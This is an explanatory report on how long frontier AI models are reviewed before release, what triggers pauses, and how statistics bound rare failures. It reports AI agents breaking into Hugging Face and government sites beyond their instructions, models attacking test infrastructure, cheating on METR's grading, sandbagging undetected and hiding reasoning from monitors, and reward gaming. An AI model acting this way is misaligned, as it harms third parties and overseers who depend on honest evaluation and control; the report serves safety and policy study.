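# Review Periods and Measurable Triggers for Pausing AI Model Releases

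## From training to release: where a pause can fall

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and Google. Before releasing a new model, the company trains it, lets its own staff use it, tests it for dangerous abilities and decides whether to release it. The company can hold the model back at any of these steps. A government can also do so where the law gives it the power, but usually the company makes that decision itself.

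How long to hold a model is a hard question. A short review misses harm, a long one keeps a useful tool from people who need it, and those who choose between the two have pressures of their own. The harm at issue is *hidden harm*: a dangerous capability, behaviour or effect that exists but that nobody has noticed yet. Finding it takes time, and testers do not always get enough. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it had in mind would have taken too long to develop, according to miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. (An AI model compiled that list and a human spot-checked it, so it is a lead and not a record.)

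Waiting also has drawbacks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026), whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, weighs the benefits people lose by waiting against the recklessness of building too fast. Anthropic also loses money when it waits. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter piece by Tech Trenches, reports that the company's stock-market prospectus warned investors that safety measures could cost revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. Amodei has written that no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies "as a complete solution", and thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, treats that statement as conclusive.

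Officials also have their own incentives. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a broad voter backlash against AI in the American midterm elections of November 2026, which gives politicians a reason to stop even sound models. Rivalry with other states discourages them from stopping models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for slowing down but rejects a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

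### The path of one model

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a convenient example because OpenAI delayed it at several points and published its reasons.

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, and training adjusts them. In *pretraining*, researchers have the model predict enormous amounts of text, which gives it general knowledge. They then train it to be useful and follow rules, largely through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and a grading system rewards successful attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety work at both stages, from the choice of pretraining data to the grading.

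OpenAI's first halt came during training. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents working on a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI stopped certain training runs for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it isolated its training systems better and expanded its monitoring, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It did not restart a large run for future versions of Astra until 28 August.

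*Internal deployment* is the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, before or without public release. It gets little attention from outsiders, though the model may already be writing code and using tools inside the company's network. OpenAI began using Astra internally as a coding agent only after alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends, and restricted its use at first. Monitors covered every task in which the model used tools, and they paged people who could stop the work. OpenAI paused the jobs that did not yet comply with the new rules.

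A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which capabilities call for which protections. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, determined what the company had to establish before release. It has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the goal.

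*Capability tests* measure what a model can do. One of OpenAI's, ExploitBench, requires the model to build a working attack from each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning effort. The score is less informative than it looks, because in one task Astra failed with the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it recalled from its training. So OpenAI built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Much of a review's time presumably goes into building a better test after the first proves uninformative.

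In *red teaming*, people or automated attackers try to make a model misbehave. *Tests of safeguards* check whether the measures that limit misuse or harmful behaviour work. These safeguards are refusals that the developer trains into the model, classifiers that scan requests and answers, monitoring, and limits on who gets access. When tested with a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

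OpenAI also planted decoys in its hardest hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack the test's own infrastructure. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated its account to caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI has mostly seen such evasion when it asked for it. If a model did this unasked, running the same tests for more days would not help much.

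*External evaluators* are organisations outside the company that get early access to a model. Irregular, a security firm, tested Astra's hacking ability, and SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested its biology capabilities. SecureBio's testers gave an answer full credit for the first time on a test of evading biosecurity screening, but their expert reviewers had doubts about the answer's efficiency and reliability and left open whether it would work in practice. Those deciding on a release get many findings like this, which seem alarming but whose practical importance is hard to judge.

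OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* describes who made release decisions as of February 2025. A preparedness team measured capabilities. A Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company, judged the risk and made recommendations to the leadership. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw major releases and could delay one until the company had resolved the safety concerns. At that time, OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards. It has since dropped that rule. For Astra, it asked whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", a test that leaves more to judgment.

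On the day of release OpenAI published a *system card*, a developer's report of what it tested and what it found. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, and that ChatGPT's paying customers and outside developers would follow "in the coming days". OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers. The rollout resembles a *staged release*, in which a developer opens a model to growing groups of users and runs checks between the steps. However, a gap of a few days leaves time to notice only fairly obvious failures.

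After general release, classifiers monitor Astra's reasoning and actions and stop a task that looks unauthorised. A ChatGPT user may then have to approve the action, while a task that runs through a developer's own software ends. OpenAI had used the same kind of monitoring inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor because it has more control over the reasoning it writes out and is less likely to put incriminating material there. OpenAI also continued to review its evidence after release, and on 22 September it corrected a set of health scores in the system card because it had misconfigured the original test.

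### Four ways to hold a model back

A *review window* is a set period before a release decision in which people test the model and consider the results. A company can set one for itself, or a government can impose one, as with the 30-day federal review in the United States. Depending on the scheme, the window opens when a version is ready for testing or when the developer notifies the reviewer. It ends with a decision. If the period runs out without one, a *default rule* determines whether the developer may release the model or must hold it, and an understaffed reviewer may reach that point often. The public does not have the model while the window is open, so the review can still prevent every harm that depends on outside users, but it does not affect what the model does inside the company.

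A *cooling-off period* is a compulsory wait that applies whether or not anyone has found a problem. Anthropic began testing one in late 2026. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable, though safety and security work can continue, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei wants a law that would set this wait at 60 to 90 days for models with a large gain in capability and let an agency extend it. The wait is meant to stop a model with an unnoticed fault from helping to build its successor before human researchers have had time to study it. It does not directly protect the public, since a company could in principle sell the model on the first day.

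An *extension* lengthens a review window beyond its normal end. A *trigger* is a condition, stated in advance, that starts a review, an extension or a suspension when met. If the condition is a measurement, the *threshold* is the value that sets off the trigger. A trigger can fail by firing on a sound model (a *false alarm*) or by not firing on a flawed one (a *miss*). OpenAI's handling of Astra came close to an extension. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing after determining that the model could reach the Critical level, and went ahead when it judged the safeguards good enough. An extension can prevent as much harm as the original window could, but only if somebody sees a warning sign before the window closes, so it does not stop harm that gives no sign in the first weeks.

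An *emergency suspension* withdraws or limits a model already in use, in response to an incident or a late discovery. It ends when whoever ordered it is satisfied that the developer has fixed the fault, or lifts the order for another reason. Because people have already used the model, a suspension can only prevent further harm. It cannot, for example, remove a working attack program that the model has already written for a user.

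A *safety body* is a committee, board or agency that may order a delay, extension or suspension. OpenAI's board committee is a safety body within a company. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei's proposed law would create or empower an external one that could block commercial releases, as well as internal training and use, if it found the risks unacceptable.

### Pauses in training, in internal use and in release

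News reports often treat different pauses as one, which is an easy mistake when a single announcement covers several. Amodei's announcement on 30 November 2026 covered three. He described a hold on the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic had improved the classifiers that catch misuse, and an earlier delay in the full internal deployment of one model, during which Anthropic limited the model's use and strengthened its monitoring. He also moved the start of pretraining for the next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

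Johnson applied the six weeks to the public release of the latest model, but appears to have confused two decisions. Mathur and Mynavi News apply the six weeks to pretraining, and Tech Trenches quotes Amodei saying the same. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also refers to training in its headline. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* refers to release in its headline, but correctly applies the six weeks to pretraining further down.

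Pauses at these stages prevent different things. A pause in training delays the creation of a more capable model. It leaves every finished model on sale, and Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement. A pause in internal deployment keeps a finished model away from the company's own code and computers. A pause in release keeps it from customers, though staff may continue to use it.

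*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) covers two separate decisions OpenAI made in September 2026. OpenAI held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks and which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour. A week earlier, it had paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without permission. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra protected future customers, but it could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face that summer, because the agents responsible were taking part in one of OpenAI's own tests. Only a halt or tighter controls inside the company could have prevented the break-in.

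### Why open weights cannot come back

Whether an emergency suspension can work depends on where the model's weights are. OpenAI runs Astra on computers it controls, and customers receive the model's answers but not its weights. OpenAI can therefore restrict what the model will do for a suspicious account, add a classifier overnight, or shut the model off for everyone, though users would keep the answers they already have.

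A developer that publishes *open weights* lets anyone download the model and run it on their own hardware. The developer can later delete its own copy, change the licence and ask hosting sites to take the files down, which would slow new downloads, but it cannot reach copies people have already made. The files do not include the classifiers and account limits. Refusals are part of the weights, but a user with modest skill can weaken or remove them by training the model further. The decision to publish is therefore the last point at which anyone can reliably hold an open-weight model back, and whatever a review misses stays in circulation. A developer can reduce this risk by serving the model first and publishing the weights some months later, when it knows more about how people use the model and how it fails.

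If someone steals a model's weights during internal deployment, the effect is the same as if the developer had published them before the review window closed. Neither an extension nor a suspension will bring them back. Anthropic gave better protection of its weights as one reason for putting off pretraining, and Mathur reports that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

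## How long reviews last and what starts the clock

The length of a review is only a rough guide to how thorough it is. Reviewers who spend 30 days on an unfinished model may learn less than reviewers who spend a week on the final one. It also matters whether the period ends when the public gets the model or when a few chosen partners do. To compare two reviews, readers need to know what starts the clock, which version the reviewers test, what access they have, how long they get, what can stop the clock and what happens when time runs out.

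### The parts of a review clock

If the clock starts when the developer notifies the reviewer, the review may lose several days while the two sides sign agreements and set up accounts. Starting it once reviewers have a working model avoids that loss. The American executive order of June 2026 counts backwards from a planned release, so if the developer finishes the model a week late and keeps the launch date, the review is a week shorter.

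A review can also start on a calendar date not tied to a release. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes one such review by METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. A review on a fixed date can cover internal deployment, for which a review before public release often comes too late.

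The version matters because developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it. They save intermediate versions, called *checkpoints*, and send one or more to the testers. According to miclchen, METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 than the one OpenAI released, and Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Results from an earlier checkpoint may not hold for a new one, so testers must either take the time to repeat every test or rely on the developer's word that little has changed.

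Access determines how much reviewers can learn in a day. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards) and the model's raw *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also answered questions about risks inside the company. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR reports that it did not change any conclusions as a result of OpenAI's review.

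Even with this access, METR did not get a usable measurement. It tried to estimate Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one case it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond existing models, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. More days would probably have helped only if METR had used them to build tasks that are harder to cheat on.

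For some questions, testers' access matters more than the length of the review. METR worries that further training could teach models to hide misbehaviour from the company's monitors. It thinks testers cannot rule this out in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Even a year might not be enough for testers who work only through a remote connection.

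A rule can also pause the clock, for instance while reviewers wait for the developer to repair their access or answer a question. The American order has no such provision, so a developer that answers slowly uses up the reviewers' time.

The default rule also determines who bears the burden of an unfinished review. It falls on the public if the default is to release the model, and on the developer and its customers if the default is to hold it. In a voluntary review, the default is nearly always release because the outside reviewer has no power to prevent it.

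### How long outside testers have had

Developers often don't publish how long outside testing lasted. miclchen lists only models for which someone gave a duration, so the cases may not be typical.

GPT-4 is the usual historical comparison. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before it released the model, but did not state how long each expert had access. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days for tests that had previously taken months (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*). In the table below, "UK AISI" is the British government's AI Security Institute and "CAISI" is its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. All entries except the newspaper report come from miclchen's list.

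| Model and release | Tester | Access before release | Work reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before | Not stated |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red teamers | About 2.5 months (inferred) | Continued after release, to late June |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | From 9 days before | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | Not stated |
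| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Not stated | Mostly within one week |
| OpenAI's newest models, April 2025 | Staff and outside groups | "Days" (Financial Times) | Not stated |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Not stated | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | From 4 weeks before | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | From 7 days before | Less than a week |
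| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | From 4 November | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | From 11 days before | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | Included at least 2–3 days of red teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Not stated | 8 days, on two checkpoints |

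Testing time is much shorter than it was for GPT-4, but it has not fallen steadily. METR had longer with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.5 six months earlier. Testers of the same model also get different amounts of time, so a complaint from one does not establish how long the others had. The Financial Times reported that some people testing o3 got less than a week, while METR said its own work on that model took three weeks.

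OpenAI's system card put METR's work on o3 at 15 days, while METR put it at three weeks. Three weeks contain 15 working days, so perhaps OpenAI left out weekends, although the two may also have counted from different dates. A law that sets a review length would have to define which days count and when the count starts.

METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. The review window therefore lasted four weeks, with three for the evaluation and six days for OpenAI to consider the preliminary results. It is unclear whether METR could still use the model during those six days. A useful review includes time for the company to decide how to respond to the results. If testers work until the evening before a launch, the company can do little about a bad result except cancel the launch, which few people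 inside it will want to do.

A week-long review may also include only a few days of red teaming. CAISI had one week to test Claude Opus 4.5, with at least two to three days of red teaming documented. The rest may have been spent on preparation, automated tests or analysis. Anthropic acknowledged giving outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 "fairly short notice", which makes a short window worse because testers have little time to prepare before it opens.

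The length of a review in days also doesn't show how many people worked on it. Microsoft had more than 70 experts test GPT-5 for several weeks, across several checkpoints. A team that size can put in more hours in three days than two people can in a month. But Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so its work can't replace an independent review. Adding staff also doesn't speed up some tasks, because an experiment may take a week to run and someone has to read the results before designing the next one.

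Public information is less exact for the most recent models. OpenAI called the testing before GPT-5.6's general release its "most extensive evaluation period yet", a description that gives no duration. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a joint evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, but doesn't give its length. Companies could easily fix this by publishing, for each outside tester, the dates access began and ended, the checkpoints supplied and the number of days worked.

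### Four weeks in Europe

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary and helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers models that could cause large-scale harm. Companies that sign it promise to give evaluators of these models enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix errors in them, run them and analyse the results.

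The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time, describing a period of at least that length as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". A signatory could argue that a particular test needs less, and a new kind of test may need more. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations that miclchen also quotes, uses the same number but describes it as "often necessary" for substantially novel systems.

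Most of the documented windows are shorter than the Code's 20 business days. The period from 10 July to the day before GPT-5's release was exactly 20 business days, but METR worked for three weeks, or about 15 business days, and the Code's figure refers to time spent working. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the Code's figure. The comparison is slightly unfair because an outside tester may bring a finished test and run it quickly, but it suggests that outside testers have mostly been repeating tests they already had.

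The time applies to both the company's own evaluators and outside ones. Besides time, the Code lists access to the version with the fewest safeguards, information about training data and earlier results, computing power, staff and engineering help. This is sensible, because a long test might not finish in 20 days without enough computing power.

A signatory may go without outside evaluators if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days as one way to search, so a company that starts looking late could add four weeks to its schedule before any testing begins.

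None of this gives a regulator four weeks with the model. The company itself judges whether the risks are acceptable, and it has promised to hold the model back if they are not. It must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the day the model goes on the market. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days later if the Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report without delay. The Office may not see the complete evidence until people have been using the model for three weeks.

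Under the Code, a company that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier case for safety must complete a new assessment before the changed version goes on the market. The company has some room to decide whether a change is that serious, and therefore whether the clock starts again.

### Thirty days in the United States

President Trump signed the American order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and design a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies, and can then give the government access to it for up to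 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".

Those partners are organisations that get a model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Their access comes before general release, so the 30 days end before the public gets the model. SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, wrongly described the period as leading up to public release. Partner access could begin long before public release, because the order sets no length for the partner stage. OpenAI, for example, first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

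The order also sets no time limit for deciding whether a model is covered. If that decision takes two weeks and the developer keeps its planned date, the government may have only about two weeks left for the review. When the period ends, the developer can release the model. Trump expressly ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence or approval before release. The government can still warn the company about its findings or ask it to wait.

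An earlier draft, which Politico published on 22 May, allowed the government a longer review of up to 90 days. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), a consultant said that Trump had planned to sign that version in late May but postponed it after objections from industry, including from his former AI adviser David Sacks. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* notes that both the draft and the signed order ruled out mandatory licensing, although some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves American medicines.

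The 30 days look like a compromise between 14 and 90, and I know of no published calculation behind any of the three.

 Senator Mark Warner's bill would set yet another length, 45 days.

The pace of releases partly explains why companies resisted 90 days. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading company's frontier releases at 49 days in the first months of 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. If every release required a 90-day review, a company releasing at that pace would have almost two models under review at any time (90 ÷ 49 ≈ 1.8). A 30-day review would end 19 days before the next model arrived. The actual load would be lighter, since the order covers only models above the hacking threshold.

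Security specialists disagreed about whether 30 days is enough. Klaas Meinke of the security firm Hadrian told SC Media that it is, because the dangers fall into known categories and the tests are fairly straightforward once a framework exists. This is plausible if the government has already built the test, but less so if the model cheats on it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on METR's. John Watters of iCOUNTER considered 30 days a reasonable start, but wanted reviewers to study how attackers would use a model at scale, which takes more than technical testing. Diana Kelley of Noma Security pointed out that risks change after release, when customers connect a model to their own data and systems. A longer review before release would not reveal much about those connections.

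Staffing may matter as much as the number of days. A 30-day limit gives a well-staffed team with its tests ready plenty of time, but a team with several models waiting would struggle to meet it. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs noted that the administration was proposing large cuts to CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency that helps run the scheme.

Europe's 20 business days are four calendar weeks, so the European and American periods are almost the same length. But the European period is a suggested minimum for testing, while the American one is a maximum for government access. A developer could therefore give the government three days and still comply with the order.

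### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a proposal on 14 July 2026 that starts with the same 30 days and later changes the default rule. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes the proposed body as a watchdog that could screen the most advanced models. Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* compares it to FINRA, the organisation through which the American securities industry regulates itself under federal oversight. Industry would probably provide most of the money, and independent experts would sit on the board.

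Under Hassabis's proposal, companies would at first voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. "Up to 30 days" would then no longer be an adequate rule, because Hassabis does not say whether a developer could release a model if the testing body had not finished by day 30.

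His tests would cover more than the order's, including biological threats, attempts to get round safeguards and signs of deception. The body would update them perhaps every quarter. It would eventually write its own tests and keep them secret from developers, so that they could not train their models to pass. Writing and updating tests takes skilled staff and preparation between reviews. If the body did that work only after a model arrived, much of the 30 days would be gone before testing began.

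### What deadlines do to reviewers

Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to decide on most applications within a fixed number of months. A drug is not approved automatically if the FDA misses its deadline, but the agency has reason to meet its targets because Congress must renew the fee programme every few years.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) studied new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2005. They found that after review deadlines were introduced, decisions bunched in the weeks just before a deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have later safety problems, such as a withdrawal from the market or a new warning of the most serious kind.

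The FDA disputed the data, and the researchers published corrected figures, so the effect size in the original article is unreliable. Because withdrawals are rare, misclassifying a few drugs can also change such a result considerably. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and colleagues, 2012) again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems, but it shares an author with the original article, so it is not a fully independent check.

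The link could also arise without any rushing, because difficult applications take longer to review and may pile up near the deadline, and those drugs may have more safety problems later. Drugs approved soon after a deadline also had slow reviews, so comparing the two groups helps separate the explanations. If the drugs approved after the deadline turn out safer, the deadline itself is more likely to be the cause.

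The better-supported finding is that reviewers with a fixed deadline tend to finish on that date, whether or not the evidence is ready, and this probably applies to AI too. FDA reviewers have months and can refuse approval, while reviewers under the American AI order have at most 30 days and no power to refuse. If they run out of time, they will probably warn the developer late or not at all.

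## What a review of a given length can find

Reviewers can look for a hidden fault by running the model many times and counting how often it misbehaves, or by having skilled people search for a weakness they suspect. Simple formulas roughly estimate how much an extra week would help each method. The formulas rest on assumptions that often fail in practice, and when they do, extra days may help very little.

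### Counting rare failures

If a model misbehaves in a share p of conversations, testers who run n independent conversations will see nothing wrong with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, they need about 3/p conversations, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. By the same calculation, if n conversations produce no case, testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*.

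Testers need about 300,000 conversations, or 30 days at 10,000 a day, for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. After a week they have only an even chance. If users hold ten million conversations a day after release, the same fault will occur about 100 times a day. For this reason Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect behaviour unseen in testing to become prominent once the model is public.

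A longer window lowers the bound only in proportion to its length. If testers continue for 90 days and still see no cases, they can put the rate below 1 in 300,000, which allows for up to 33 cases a day. How much that matters depends on the fault, because 33 usable sets of instructions for a weapon each day would be a disaster, while the same number of rude replies would be a nuisance.

With 30 times the hardware, testers could run the 300,000 conversations in one day instead of 30. Shortening a review this way is harder with agents, which may work on a single task for hours. In 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests, and Anthropic reports that each of those runs took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. To complete 300,000 ten-hour runs in 30 days, testers would need to have more than 4,000 running at once.

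Testers also have to recognise the fault when it occurs. Because 300,000 transcripts are too many to read by hand, they usually have another model grade them. If the grader detects only half the cases, the testers need 600,000 conversations. If it also wrongly flags one sound conversation in 1,000, they get about 100 false alarms for every real case in the transcripts. Finding one real case shows only that the fault exists. To estimate its rate to within about 20%, testers need around 100 cases, which would take almost three years at 10,000 conversations a day.

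*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some questions produced a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. It proposes a method for estimating the probability of such rare answers with 5% of the usual number of samples. If the same reduction applied to the example above, the 30 days would shrink to a day and a half. But the method requires a particular question and a grader for a particular harm, so testers must already know what they are looking for.

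*PosteriorBench* (2026) is less encouraging. It tested whether any method could find realistic examples of seven simple behaviours, such as using a swear word or a Chinese character, with less computation than mass sampling. For comparison, researchers collected true examples by drawing 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from a small model. No method was both efficient and faithful, even though a short computer rule can recognise a swear word, which is much easier than recognising deception.

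### When more tests do not help

The 3/p rule assumes independent tests. If whether a fault appears depends almost entirely on the question, asking 3,000 different questions 100 times each produces 300,000 answers but something closer to 3,000 independent tests. Seeing no failures would then show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Another month of testing would lower that limit much only if testers asked new questions.

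The rate also depends on what people ask. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often a prompt makes a model use an extreme amount of computing resources. The estimates for 12 models varied substantially across both models and sets of prompts. Finding no such cases with one set of prompts therefore doesn't bound the rate for another, and the prompts testers write may be unlike those of customers.

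OpenAI has tried to solve this by replaying real conversations. In June 2026 it announced that it had begun using the method in its reviews before release (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*). In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model then measures the rate of misbehaviour in these replies. After release, they apply the same grader to real traffic and compare the two rates.

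The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. The simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour's rate would rise or fall in 84% of cases where the true rate had changed by at least half. It was right 92% of the time on the types of forbidden content that could be compared, against 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

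For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each behaviour would be as common as in the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of earning credit in training without properly doing the task, which OpenAI had first seen in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. By the 3/p rule, testers would need about 8,500 conversations to see the fault at its real rate, but about 176,000 at the simulated rate. Most of the gap came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, for instance in how the model's tools behaved. Spending a few days repairing the simulation would have helped far more than running it unchanged for months.

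Even a faithful simulation can miss rare misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues expected to detect a new kind only if it occurred at a rate of at least about 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000. With ten million conversations a day, a fault just below that rate would occur almost 300 times daily. Their data also leave out business customers, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding product, so they are less informative about the settings in which agents do the most work.

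Some harms appear only when real people use a model. Replaying old conversations in a simulation cannot show how people change their behaviour when they get a better model, because the users' messages were written to the old one and the simulation stops after one reply. For example, someone may come to rely on a chatbot over several months. A developer can find such harm only by continuing to check after release, preferably while few people have access.

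### Forecasting from a small sample

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) attempts to predict failures that have not yet appeared in testing. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still answer it once in a thousand attempts. The paper calls this rate the request's *elicitation probability*. It is more informative than a single refusal, because a tester who tries a request once will probably see a refusal whether it succeeds once in a thousand attempts or once in a billion, and the first is more worrying.

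Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the worst of a million requests is likely to be worse than the worst of a thousand. To estimate how much worse, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the share S of requests scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

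ln S = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the score they expect from the worst of n requests. They then convert that score back to a probability.

The forecasting method was tested on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. Using 900 requests, it forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. That is good enough for an early warning but poor for a firm limit, since a forecast of 1 in 10,000 could mean a true risk of 1 in 1,000. Across wider tests of the worst request, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

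The time saved depends on how testers measure the probabilities. In most experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model, which takes a single pass. An outside tester who sees only the answers has to send the same request repeatedly. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues drew 100 answers per request, and at that rate 900 requests require 90,000 answers.

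The forecasts also assume that requests after release resemble those in the test, but in greater numbers. A determined attacker adapts to the model, and Jones and colleagues did not test that case. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes their method as suited to anticipating when failures will emerge at scale, and proposes a different one for precisely estimating the probability of a single known event. Reviewers could use the forecasts to choose where to look, then measure the worst candidates directly.

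### Searching with experts

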